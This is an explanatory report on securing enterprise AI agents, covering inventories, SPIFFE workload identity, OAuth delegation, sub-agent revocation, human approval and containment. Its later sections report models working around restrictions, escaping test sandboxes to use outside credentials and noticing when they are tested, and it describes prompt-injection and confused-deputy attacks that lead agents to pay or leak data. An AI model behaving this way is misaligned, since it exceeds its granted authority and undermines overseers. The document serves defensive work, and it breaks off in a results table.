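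Comparing two of these lists gives a rough estimate of how many agents both have missed. Suppose the access grants reveal 60 agents and the traffic records reveal 50, with 30 on both lists. The company has found 80 different agents. The traffic records include half of the agents on the grants list, so if they include half of all agents, there are about 100 in total and 20 remain undiscovered. Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The method assumes that appearing on one list makes an agent neither more nor less likely to appear on the other. If agents that escape one search are more likely to escape the other, the true number is higher.

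### An inventory record for the invoice agent

The search produces a list of names, which the company then has to turn into records it can act on. For the invoice agent, a record might look like this:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Name and number | Invoice agent, AG-014 |
| Purpose | Check suppliers' invoices and pay those that match an approved order |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable; the finance systems manager is deputy |
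| Status | Approved and in production |
| Model and runtime | A provider's model; the harness runs in the company's cloud account |
| Identity | Its own account, which no employee or other program uses |
| Data it can read | Purchase orders, vendor records, the invoice mailbox |
| Actions it can take | Submit payments up to a set limit; email existing suppliers |
| Actions that need approval | Larger payments, changes to bank details, any new or renewed contract |
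| Logs | Payment system, mailbox and harness, with copies in the central log store |
| How to stop it | The on-call security engineer ends the task and withdraws the agent's credentials |
| Known gaps | The mailbox does not limit which messages the agent can read |
| Last confirmed | 1 October 2026, from cloud account records and payment-system logins |
| Next review | 4 January 2027, or earlier if the model, tools, access or owner change |

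The entry for known gaps matters because an agent can pass the six tests on one system and fail them on another. The last confirmation should come from the systems rather than the agent's owner, who may not know that an update has given the agent a new tool.

Unapproved agents need records too. Microsoft recommends that the registry cover them alongside approved and third-party agents. Most fields will be blank at first, but the record can still list who is investigating the agent, what access it appears to have and the date by which the company will approve or remove it.

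### Keeping the inventory current

An annual staff survey would soon be out of date because agents are getting easier to connect to new tools, partly because AI now helps write the connections. The UK's AI Security Institute detected AI assistance in 55 per cent of newly created MCP servers in January 2026, up from 6 per cent a year earlier.

The Cloud Security Alliance recommends treating the creation of an agent as a governance event, in which someone must name an owner, document the purpose and review the permissions. The simplest way to enforce this is for the identity team to issue no account or key without an inventory number. The agent's inventory record should be reopened when its model changes, a connector is added or its owner leaves.

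Some agents will still avoid this process, so the security team has to keep repeating the search. Mismatches with the inventory call for different responses:

- If an agent appears in the search but not in the inventory, the team restricts its access while it looks for an owner.
- If an agent appears in the inventory but not in the search, the owner confirms whether it still runs. If it does, the search has a blind spot that may hide other agents.
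- If an agent has more access than its record shows, the owner justifies the extra access or the team removes it.

Old agents are easy to neglect because nobody relies on them. Only 21 per cent of respondents in the Token Security survey had a formal process for retiring agents, and the Cloud Security Alliance warns that many agents keep their permissions and credentials long after anyone needs them. A company should therefore close an agent's record only after someone has revoked its credentials and checked that every connected system has removed its access.

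## What does a managed identity for an agent consist of?

Suppose the invoice agent, a nightly reporting script and a purchasing tool all use the same key for the payment system. One night, a request with that key sends money to an unknown supplier. The log shows the key but not the program, so the security team can't tell which of the three sent the request. Replacing the key would stop the agent, but also the other two programs. Having the agent use the finance clerk's login would cause the same two problems.

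NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post that draws on public comments about agent identity, explains that an API key does not prove who is calling a service. The key is a fixed secret that programs commonly use to make such calls. Any person or program with a copy can use it, and people often leave copies in configuration files and logs. This is especially serious for payments and health records, where nobody should be able to deny having made a transaction.

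Running agents on shared API keys seems to be common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which 45.6 per cent of organisations did so, while only 21.9 per cent treated agents as independent identities. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and access rights, all tied to the user or system that operates it.

### The layers of an agent's identity

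A name and a key are not enough to reconstruct what an agent did. OpenAI recommends combining several kinds of information: the agent's software, its running process, its task and often the client and session. With the owner and number from its inventory record added, the invoice agent's layers might look like this:

| Layer | Example | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Head of accounts payable | Until someone else takes over |
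| Identifier | AG-014 | The agent's whole life |
| Software and model | Versions of the harness, model, instructions and tools | Until one of them changes |
| Running workload | One process in the company's cloud account, with its own credential | Until the process stops; the credential expires sooner |
| Task | Check this morning's invoices for the finance clerk | Until the work is finished |
| Client and session | The harness's current connection to the payment system | Until the session ends |

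The software layer is a bill of materials, which lists the agent's components and gives evidence of where they came from. The client is the program the agent uses to reach a service, usually its harness.

Each layer helps with a different part of an investigation. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, investigators can use the session to find the connection that carried the payment, and the task to see whose invoices the agent was processing. The software record may show that the company changed the model the day before. The owner can decide whether the agent should keep running.

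Booth and colleagues asked the public whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only for a task. Some of the data should be fixed and some should not, but the sources disagree about how long the agent's own identity should last. Otsuka and colleagues describe the identity of a configured agent as lasting for a session or task. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the IETF, requires exactly one identifier per agent and relies on it staying the same for the lifetime of the workload identity. A temporary identity may suit a coding agent that exists only to fix one bug. The invoice agent runs every morning, so investigators need a stable name to follow its work over months.

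Companies can also run many copies of the same agent. The copies may share an identifier, but each copy needs its own credential so that the security team can stop it without stopping the others.

Identity is also harder to manage when agents start other agents. At an IETF meeting in July 2026, Karthik Rampalli described sub-agents that use their parent's credentials, which makes every request appear to come from the parent. If a malicious email hijacked a sub-agent of the invoice agent, the payment system could not tell which of the two was making a request. Rampalli proposed recording the delegation at each step. Another participant asked how agents could share a credential if using it required proof of a private key.

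### How SPIFFE issues an identity

A workload identity is a verifiable identity for a running piece of software. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a widely used open standard for issuing these identities, and SPIRE is software that implements it. Otsuka and colleagues consider SPIFFE and related IETF work the most mature option for authenticating agents.

For the invoice agent, the process could work as follows:

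1. An administrator registers the identifier `spiffe://company/finance/invoice-agent`. The first part names the trust domain, within which systems accept the same issuing authority, and the rest names the agent. The administrator also specifies what a process must look like to receive this identity, for example that it runs a particular container image in the company's cloud account.
2. The harness starts and asks SPIRE for an identity. It needs no stored password to do so.
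3. SPIRE carries out attestation, which means that it examines the process and its surroundings and compares them with the registration.
4. If they match, SPIRE issues a short-lived credential called an SVID (SPIFFE Verifiable Identity Document). In its certificate form, the SVID links the agent's identifier to a cryptographic key.
5. The harness connects to the payment system. Each side presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key.
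6. SPIRE renews the SVID automatically before it expires. Kasselman and colleagues want renewal to include another check of the agent and its environment.

The company chooses how much evidence to demand in the third step. Kasselman and colleagues suggest that one signal may be enough for a low-risk agent, while a riskier agent might need several independent ones, such as evidence from a security chip and proof of where the software came from.

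Short credential lifetimes limit the damage from theft. If an SVID lasts for an hour, a thief can use a stolen copy for at most an hour. The company can also cut off an agent by refusing to renew its credential, without notifying every system the agent uses. But an agent can make many payments in an hour, so the company still needs a faster way to stop it.

SPIFFE can issue a certificate, which is useless without its private key, or a bearer token, which anyone with a copy can use until it expires. A newer form of token requires the holder to prove that it has a key. For an agent that can pay suppliers, a credential tied to a key is the better choice where the payment system supports it.

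Certificates identify only the two ends of a connection. If the agent reaches the payment system through a gateway, the payment system may see the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's. Kasselman and colleagues therefore describe ways for an agent to sign individual requests, much as Meunier and Major propose for agents that visit websites. The signature stays with the request as it passes through the gateway.

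### What the credential proves

Otsuka and colleagues write that workload identity "authenticates the container and not the content". A valid certificate and proof that the process holds its key show the payment system that the process passed the company's checks, but the process could still pay the wrong supplier.

A prompt injection that makes the agent change a supplier's bank details, for example, does not alter the container image or the cloud account. Both still match the registration, so SPIRE still issues the next credential.

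Attestation can also miss changes to the agent itself. If its standing instructions are in a database outside the container, someone can edit them without altering the image. The model may run on a provider's servers, which the company's check of its own container does not cover. A provider may publish a model card, a document describing the model's training and intended use, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that it offers no cryptographic guarantee about which model is running. The company has to rely on the provider for that part of the software record.

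Kasselman and colleagues forbid giving the model access to any of the agent's credentials. The harness should keep them out of the text the model processes, so an injected instruction cannot make the model reveal them. This protects the credentials from theft but does not prevent a confused deputy attack.

### From registration to retirement

Once an agent has its inventory record, the identity team can open the accounts it needs.

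Many companies automate this step for employees with SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management), a standard way for one system to create, change and remove accounts in others. When a new clerk joins, for example, the company's directory can use SCIM to open accounts in the mailbox and finance systems. Booth and colleagues describe SCIM as a potential way to manage agents' identities too. SCIM does not authenticate an agent or decide what the agent may do, and it works only with applications that support it.

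A change that reopens the inventory record does not always call for a new identity. A sensible rule is to keep the same identifier as long as the agent's purpose stays the same:

| Change | Identifier | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| New model or harness version | Keep | Update the software record and test the agent again |
| New tool or wider data access | Keep | Approve the new access before the agent can use it |
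| Move to another runtime | Keep | Update the properties that SPIRE checks |
| New owner | Keep | Have the new owner review and accept the agent's access |
| Different purpose | Replace | Register a new agent and retire the old one |

SPIRE can enforce some of these reviews. If the registration names a specific container image, a new version of the harness does not receive a credential until an administrator updates the registration. A model change at the provider does not trigger this check, so the company needs another way to learn of it, such as a contract that requires the provider to give notice.

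An agent needs an identity separate from its owner's because the owner may leave the company. If the invoice agent uses the head of accounts payable's login, it will stop when the company closes that account, perhaps in the middle of a payment run. If it uses an API key that person created, it may keep running for years with nobody responsible for it.

If an agent has a separate identity, it can keep running when its owner leaves, while the company transfers responsibility for it. As part of the leaver process, the company should search the inventory for every agent the person owns and pass each one to a deputy. If nobody accepts an agent by a set date, the identity team should suspend it. The company must also end any authority the departing person delegated to agents, including agents other people own.

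When the company retires an agent, it should first stop the agent's work and delete its SPIRE registration so that it cannot obtain new credentials. It can then close the agent's accounts and revoke any older passwords or keys. It should keep the identifier in its records but never give it to another agent. If the company reused AG-014 for a new agent, that agent could inherit access that someone forgot to remove, and investigators might attribute the old agent's actions to the new one. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a draft by an Anthropic employee for platforms that host many agents, also proposes identifiers that nobody can reassign.

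### What current products do

HashiCorp's Vault, a product for storing passwords and keys, has supported SPIFFE authentication since version 1.21, according to Otsuka and colleagues. This could help if the invoice agent needs to use an old vendor database that accepts only a password. The harness could identify itself to Vault with its SVID, retrieve the password and use it without including it in the model's prompt.

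AI and data providers are also replacing fixed keys with workload identity federation, which lets a program use an identity from its own organisation to obtain short-lived access to another organisation's service. With federation, the invoice agent's harness can call a provider's model without storing a permanent API key. The minutes of the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), a June meeting on workload identity, link to federation instructions from OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake. At the working group's July meeting, one of its chairs said that the three implementations differ, so a company may have to configure each provider separately.

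Other products manage the lifecycle rather than the credentials. Otsuka and colleagues report that Saviynt manages employees, machine identities and privileged access on one platform, and that RadiantOne links identity records held in separate systems. In their April 2026 paper, they reported finding no single product that covered an agent's enrolment, its authorisation at runtime and accountability for its behaviour, though products may have changed since. A buyer can ask a vendor to disable one copy of an agent without disabling another copy or the owner's account.

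### Employee, machine account, insider or something new?

Security teams already have procedures for employees and machine accounts, and may be inclined to treat agents as one or the other. The choice affects which team manages the agent and which controls it receives.

Unlike an employee, an agent has no legal standing and cannot use a fingerprint or approve a sign-in on its own phone. A company can also run a thousand copies of it at once. OpenAI therefore advises companies not to treat agents' identities as workforce identities, even when an agent works closely with one person. Some practices for managing employees are still useful for agents, including a defined role, a supervisor, regular access reviews and a formal exit. Many machine accounts lack these.

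Kasselman and colleagues take the machine-account view. Their draft defines an agent as a workload, and at the June meeting they argued that AI is software, so the industry is not starting from scratch. In a similar proposal to NIST, the identity vendor Spruce Systems (2026) suggested that a company give the agent's environment an identity, much as it gives that environment storage and network access. With this approach, companies can already use attestation, short-lived credentials and automatic renewal.

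Some participants at the July meeting objected to the draft's definition. One did not believe that all agents are workloads, and asked whether an agent with only a client ID and a secret would count. Another thought the draft conflated different concepts. The definition fits the invoice agent in its container well, but is less suited to a coding agent that runs under a developer's account on a laptop, because the operating system may not distinguish the agent from the developer.

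The insider-risk view starts from the access an agent already has. Cosgrove (2026) argues in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it* that agents amplify existing risks through inherited access. NIST warns that an agent may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access while pursuing its goal. Insider-risk teams already look for misuse by people with valid logins, and a hijacked agent can look similar. But their usual warning signs, such as a grievance or a resignation, don't help with agents, and an outsider's email may have caused the misuse.

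Some researchers and vendors want a new identity category for agents. Aegis Labs (2026) told NIST that agents are a third class of actor, distinct from people and service accounts, and proposed a separate authorisation model based on its own specifications. Otsuka and colleagues reach a similar conclusion on broader grounds, noting that the same agent can respond differently to the same input and that anyone with the model's weights can copy it. They want companies to compare what an agent is supposed to be with what it does, and to treat the match between the two as part of its identity.

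This disagreement is partly about the meaning of "identity". Kasselman and colleagues can accept that agents are unpredictable and still identify them as workloads, because they handle permissions and monitoring separately. Otsuka and colleagues include behaviour in identity, so for them a credential alone is never enough. Otsuka and colleagues are right that existing systems leave a gap, but a CISO cannot wait until standards and products exist for a new category.

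For now, the machine-account approach is the best basis for an agent's credentials. The company should also give each agent a named owner and an exit process, as it would an employee, and have its insider-risk team watch agents with sensitive access. The argument for a new category of identity is strongest where nobody can specify in advance the minimum access an agent needs.

### The state of the standards

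Booth and colleagues released their concept paper in February 2026 and accepted comments until 2 April. The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a talk Galluzzo is due to give on 10 November. NIST plans to follow the paper with a project that demonstrates how to identify, authenticate and authorise agents. The project's unfinished practice guide is meant to include examples built in NIST's laboratories from commercial products.

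The NCCoE, the NIST centre running the project, has since released a summary of the comments, opened an online resource hub and begun accepting feedback continuously. The project page has "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper had "AI". The project still concerns software agents in companies, and the paper's title contains "AI", so readers looking for the documents should search for both terms.

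The work appears to be heading toward existing standards. In its blog post, NIST recommends building on them and names SPIFFE and OAuth 2.0 as suitable for companies' own agents.

The IETF is moving in the same direction. Its working group on workload identity, WIMSE, has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with a working-group version, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. The draft is a starting point for the group's work, not a finished standard. Its six original authors work for Defakto Security, Amazon's cloud business, Zscaler, Ping Identity, OpenAI and Okta, so companies that sell related products have shaped it from the start.

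The draft explains how to combine existing protocols instead of inventing a new one. This should make it easier to adopt, but at the June meeting Yaron Sheffer compared it to a shopping list of standards. He supported the work but wanted it to explain more clearly how the WIMSE and OAuth parts fit together. The draft also leaves the format of a company's access policies and its compliance criteria out of scope.

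Some of its foundations are also unfinished. According to API Evangelist, none of the WIMSE group's documents has yet become an RFC, the IETF's format for published standards. The group's charter covers the identity of running software but excludes static software identity and supply chains. Companies will therefore still need another way to record an agent's software and model versions after WIMSE finishes its work.

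## How is an agent's authority limited to its task?

Suppose a finance clerk asks the invoice agent to process invoices. The agent has its own workload identity, so the payment system can identify which program is calling. The system must also determine who the agent is working for and how much of that person's authority it has been given.

An agent can make a payment for a clerk by impersonation or delegation. In impersonation, the agent signs in as the clerk, and the log shows a payment by the clerk. In delegation, the agent presents its own identity with evidence that the clerk gave it a limited job, and the log shows both. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, an online identity standards body, reports that agents' actions often can't be distinguished from their users' and calls for delegation to replace impersonation.

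Delegation avoids the problems of a borrowed login and puts both parties' names in the log, but it does not by itself limit the agent's authority. The clerk can still delegate every right they hold, so the company also has to restrict which rights the agent receives.

### A token exchange for the invoice agent

Companies increasingly look to OAuth to limit an agent's authority to its task. It involves four parties. The clerk holds the rights, and the agent's harness is the client that requests the use of some of them. An authorisation server, often part of the company's sign-in system, issues tokens, which the payment system accepts or refuses.

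Token exchange is an extension of OAuth in which a program hands in one token and receives another. OpenAI describes a similar pattern for agents, in which a token for the whole task buys narrower, short-lived credentials for each system. For the invoice agent, it could work like this:

1. The clerk signs in and requests the work. The authorisation server issues a task token that records the clerk, the agent and the job.
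2. The agent is ready to pay a stationery bill. Its harness sends the server the task token, proof of the agent's own identity and a request for access to the payment system.
3. The server checks that the clerk may pay such bills, that the agent may act for the clerk and that the request fits the task. It then issues a new token.
4. The harness presents the new token with the payment request. The payment system checks the token and applies its own rules before it pays.

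Simplified, the second token might contain the following:

| Field | Value | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| User | Finance clerk | Lets the payment system apply the clerk's limits |
| Agent | AG-014 | Separates the agent's actions from the clerk's in the log |
| Audience | Payment system | Makes the token useless at the mailbox or any other system |
| Scope | Pay matched invoices up to £5,000 | Rules out refunds, new suppliers and larger payments |
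| Expiry | 09:35, five minutes after issue | Limits how long a thief could use a stolen copy |

The scope is the hardest field to get right. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, gives an example in which a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice. The company's policy contains both restrictions, but the system issues a token that generally permits sending email. The mail service validates the token correctly and will then deliver any message to anyone.

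The same thing happens if the payment token's scope is just "payments". To prevent this, Zhou and Zhang require that the credentials and checks together allow nothing the approved policy forbids. If a payment system accepts only broad scopes, the company has to enforce the missing limits elsewhere, such as at a gateway in front of the payment system.

### How MCP uses OAuth

When an agent uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an MCP client in its harness reaches each set of tools through an MCP server. According to South, the protocol's first design had no authentication. Its developers later chose OAuth 2.1, a stricter version of OAuth. The client obtains a token from an authorisation server and presents it to the MCP server. A safeguard called PKCE stops an attacker who intercepts the code issued at sign-in from exchanging it for a token.

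The MCP specification recommends leaving sign-in and authorisation decisions to a dedicated authorisation server instead of building them into each tool. A company can use its existing single sign-on system for this and manage its agents' tool access in one place.

In October 2025, South identified two gaps. OAuth protects the connection from the agent to the MCP server, but the server must then sign in to the payment system separately. MCP had not fully standardised this second step, and many companies wrote their own code for it. If the MCP server uses one powerful account for every caller, the payment system cannot apply the clerk's limits, and the server can become a "confused deputy" that uses its own access to do something the caller isn't allowed to do.

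The other gap is in dynamic client registration, which lets a program register itself with a server and obtain credentials. If anyone can register without signing in, the server accumulates anonymous clients. A company can avoid this on its own servers by accepting only clients it has registered itself.

Even a correct MCP connection does little to determine which actions an agent should be allowed to take. The same connector may let an agent both search support tickets and administer the ticket system, and OpenAI recommends authorising these actions separately. It also recommends testing tools in combination. A tool that reads customer records and a tool that sends email may each be acceptable alone, but together they could let an agent leak the records.

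### Effective authority

For any request, an agent should have only the authority that four sets of permissions have in common:

effective authority = user's rights ∩ agent's rights ∩ task's scope ∩ current policy

The symbol ∩ means the overlap between sets, so adding a term can shrink the result but never enlarge it. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) propose a similar rule under which an agent can open a resource only if someone with access to it has delegated that access, the agent has an active session in the right part of the organisation, and the delegation covers the resource.

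Suppose the clerk handles invoices for the London office, while the agent serves every office. The clerk has asked it to process this morning's invoices.

| Requested action | Clerk's rights | Agent's rights | Task's scope | Current policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a matched London invoice for £900 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Pay a matched invoice for the Leeds office | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |
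| Delete a duplicate of one of the invoices | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Pay a disputed invoice from last month | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Pay a supplier whose account finance froze ten minutes ago | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

The rule should include the user's rights. Without them, the clerk in the Leeds invoice example could spend another office's money by asking the agent to do it. In the government agencies' scenario about an update agent, an insider outside the privileged IT group got the agent to delete the firewall logs. Checking the insider's rights would have prevented the deletion.

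The rule needs adapting when no user is present. When the invoice agent is set to start by itself at six in the morning, the head of accounts payable can give it a standing delegation with a narrow scope and an end date. An agent that serves several people with different rights in the same chat channel is harder to handle, and South found no popular protocol for this case. A cautious company could limit such an agent to data that everyone in the channel is allowed to read, though this would make it less useful.

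### Two failures in the government guidance

The hijacked procurement agent described by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies is a confused deputy. Only the agent's own rights determined whether it could make the contract changes and payments that the attacker requested, and those rights covered them. Other agents had also come to trust its output without checking it.

Under the intersection rule, the contract system would also check that the request came from a user who may change the contract and that the task included the change. A request that starts in a compromised tool would fail both checks. The attacker could still interfere while the agent was working for a real user, but could do only what that user's task allowed.

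In the agencies' support-ticket scenario, the problem is that the company decided the third-party scheduling component's access only at start-up. It granted broad access without a thorough review, and the agent kept relying on that stored decision after an attacker took over the component.

The agencies therefore recommend that a central policy decision point check every request, and that agents provide fresh cryptographic proof before each privileged call. These checks add delay, but far less than an agent already spends waiting for its AI model to respond. Ibrahim and Li tested their design on synthetic models of file-sharing and workplace-chat permissions, the largest with about 786,000 recorded relationships. The median check took less than 7 milliseconds on an ordinary computer. In the largest models, some checks were much slower, which made the mean time roughly double that of the same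 system without agents.

A token also records an authorization decision, and its contents don't change after the server issues it. If finance freezes a supplier at 09:32, a token issued at 09:30 won't reflect the freeze. The payment system should therefore check the current policy again when it pays.

### Passing authority to a sub-agent

Suppose the invoice agent starts a sub-agent to read 40 invoices that arrived as email attachments. The sub-agent needs access to those attachments for a few minutes to return the supplier, amount and order number from each, but it doesn't need access to the payment system.

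The harness can exchange its task token for a narrower one:

| Field | Invoice agent | Sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Acting for | Finance clerk | Finance clerk, through AG-014 |
| Audience | Mailbox, order records and payment system, through separate tokens | Mailbox |
| Scope | Match and pay this morning's invoices | Read 40 named attachments |
| Expiry | End of the task | Ten minutes |
| May start other agents | Yes, one level down | No |

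The authorisation server should refuse any sub-agent token broader than the parent agent's. The agencies want each delegation to have an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants, and they say agents should never be able to change their own privileges.

If one of the invoices contains a hidden instruction to change a supplier's bank details, the sub-agent may try to follow it, but it has no access to the supplier records. Ibrahim and Li describe the same protection for coding agents, where a reading agent can't follow a malicious document's instruction to push code to production. The sub-agent could still return a false account number to the invoice agent, which has more authority. The invoice agent therefore has to take the account number for each payment from the supplier record, not from the sub-agent.

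Narrowing each token does not preserve an overall limit. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, an agent authorized to buy one item delegates the purchase to two sub-agents, each authorized to buy one item. Both stay within their own limits, but the company ends up with two items. To prevent this, the sub-agents need a shared record in which one of them reserves the purchase before making it. Checking the record and reserving the purchase must happen in a single step, or both sub-agents could reserve it.

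Retries can also cause an agent to exceed its limit. If a purchase request times out, the order may have gone through anyway. Conventional software can send the same reference number again so that the shop recognises the duplicate. An agent may instead reword the order, split it in two or try another tool, and then the shop may be unable to match the attempts.

### Withdrawing one delegation from a shared agent

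Companies often let several agents use the same specialist agent. Suppose the invoice agent and an expenses agent both delegate work to one document reader, and the company withdraws the invoice agent's delegation. If the system cuts off the reader and every agent below it, expenses processing stops too. But if the reader has passed work to an agent run by another company, a search of the first company's own records would miss that agent and leave its authority in place.

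Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat delegations as a graph, in which agents are points and each delegation is an arrow from one agent to another. When a company withdraws a delegation, the agents that lose authority are:

agents reachable before the withdrawal − agents reachable after it

An agent is reachable if an unbroken chain of valid delegations connects it to a trusted starting point. The document reader stays reachable through the expenses agent, so it keeps working, but it should keep only the permissions that the expenses agent gave it.

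If the company withdraws both delegations at once, the system has to process them together. If it processed them separately, it would find the expenses route intact when it checked the invoice delegation, and vice versa, so the reader would keep authority that the company meant to remove.

Liu and colleagues tested VERA on 500 recorded runs of workflows in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. The runs came from 25 combinations of workflow and input, and 13 of the combinations included an agent with more than one source of authority. In replays, VERA preserved a shared agent's authority in all 320 cases where the agent still had a valid route but a simple cascade would have cut it off. They did not test VERA on a live company system, and it doesn't address how quickly a withdrawal reaches every system. VERA is also the wrong response to a hijacked agent, which should lose all its authority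 at once, whoever granted it.

Revoking a credential does not stop work already under way, and Zhou and Zhang point out that it cannot recall data someone has already received.

### Human approval

A person should confirm some serious actions, such as changes to a supplier's bank details, before an agent takes them, even if they fall within its effective authority. The government agencies say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need confirmation and should consider how severe, likely and reversible the harm would be. OpenAI adds that an approval should give the agent authority for a limited time instead of widening its access permanently.

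Approval works only if the approver reads the request. In a survey of software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), only 47.7 per cent believed they read permission requests carefully, though 76.6 per cent said they took more care over requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones may be lower.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of these prompts are probably for safe commands, so the approval rate alone does not show carelessness. A better test is whether people stop dangerous commands. Hyrax, a blog that summarises Anthropic's results, reports that human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 per cent. The rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5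 per cent after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as consent fatigue or approval fatigue.

An automated classifier caught 937 of the same dangerous commands and missed 116. Anthropic used such results to justify auto mode, in which software reviews most of the agent's actions in the user's place. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and Hyrax's account is second-hand. OpenAI, which sells a competing agent, advises companies never to rely on an advisory check alone for effects that must not happen automatically. According to Hyrax, auto mode remains optional for Claude Enterprise customers, so their security teams can decide whether to use it.

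Badly designed approval prompts are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and file systems and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt did not tell the user what would happen. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the file to run.

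Letting users write rules in advance may not help much. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds. Some could set each kind of action to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions while the agent was working. Agents in this group carried out 148 actions that went beyond the user's request, 133 of them with the user's approval.

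Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found that sizeable gaps remain in usability, transparency and user control. According to South, asking people about every action wears them out, but having them approve a broad range of actions in advance gives the agent more authority than it needs.

People may do better with fewer, larger decisions. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, compared with 3 per cent of its individual prompts. They may reject many of those plans for poor quality rather than for safety, but they are at least reading them. Zhou and Zhang suggest asking the user once to approve a group of tool calls that carry out a single decision, then asking again only if the agent goes outside it.

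When the invoice agent tries to replace a supplier's bank account, the approval prompt should name the supplier, show the old and new account numbers, and explain that the request came from an email received that morning. A prompt such as "Allow supplier update?" gives the approver almost no useful information. The approval request should go to someone other than the clerk who started the task. The routine £900 payments should not produce a prompt, because the payment system can check them itself.

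### A permitted action for the wrong purpose

The document-signing subscription is still a problem because the clerk's rights, the agent's rights and current policy may all permit the payment. In that case, only the task's scope can block the renewal, and a scope of "pay suppliers" allows it.

A better scope is "pay invoices that match an approved order". The payment system can then enforce part of the agent's purpose by requiring an invoice number and an order number and checking both against the company's records. The renewal has no approved order, so the system rejects it.

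This method has limits. Suppose the company plans to leave a vendor, but last year's standing order is still open when the vendor sends a renewal invoice. The invoice matches the order, and the payment commits the company to another year. Only somebody who knew about the plan would object.

Zhou and Zhang describe several research systems that try to tie an agent's permissions more closely to its task. MiniScope works out which permissions an agent's plan requires and grants only those, but the plan may be needlessly intrusive. For example, an agent could prepare a report from local records or send a larger set of records to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need all of its permissions, even though the task did not require that plan. Zhou and Zhang want agents to look for a plan that fits within their existing authority before asking for more.

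Another system, Task Shield, checks whether each action contributes to the user's task. The renewal might well pass this check because the agent needs the signing service to process invoices. Zhou and Zhang point out that an action can be relevant to a task without being authorized.

They also separate information that helps an agent choose within its authority from requests for more authority. The supplier record may provide the account number for an approved payment. An email asking the agent to use a different account is a request for new authority, even if the email is genuine. CaMeL, another research system, separates planning from processing outside data and tracks where each value came from. A rule in such a system could refuse any account number that came from an email. That rule would not stop the renewal, because the agent decided to renew without an attacker's help.

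Tests of these systems can also miss excess authority. An agent may complete every test task correctly while holding permissions it never used, and Zhou and Zhang argue that evaluations should measure those permissions as well as the agent's behaviour.

Purpose is even harder to check when an agent only reads data. The invoice agent opens supplier records to match invoices, but it could make the same requests to compile a list of bank details for an outsider. The supplier database can limit how many records the agent opens, but the company needs controls on the agent's runtime and network to stop the list from getting out.

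## What does containment add to identity?

The invoice agent can pass every access check and still leak data, for example by copying the bank details from 3,000 supplier records and emailing the list to one of the suppliers.

Containment uses controls enforced outside the model to limit what an agent can reach and the harm it can do. This reduces the damage when a permitted request turns out to be wrong.

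### How an authorised agent does harm

The simplest cause is a mistake. The invoice agent might misread a credit note as an invoice and pay a supplier that owes the company money.

An agent may also understand its goal but pursue it by means nobody wanted, as in the subscription renewal. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. Its *How we contain Claude across products* says that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding routes around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

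Recent models seem less inclined to do this. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of the scenarios, and the newer Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real work harder to predict.

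The remaining cause is somebody else's instructions, which may arrive in a document (an indirect prompt injection) or through the agent's own user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving the company's coding agent a harmful task that looked routine. The agent sent cloud credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 runs. Filters that look for departures from the user's wishes had no departure to detect, because the user had typed the request.

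### How often prompt injections succeed

An attack's success rate means little without the number of attempts. A fraudster can send the invoice agent a new invoice every day, so the chance that at least one attempt succeeds matters more than the chance that the first one does.

The security firm Gray Swan runs a benchmark for indirect prompt injection. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), Bruce Schneier quotes the results that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5. The test used 1,130 distinct attacks across 28 scenarios involving coding, other tools and graphical interfaces, according to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). VentureBeat reports separate results for the earlier Opus 4.6. The table combines these results with other figures from Anthropic.

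| Model | What the test counted | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
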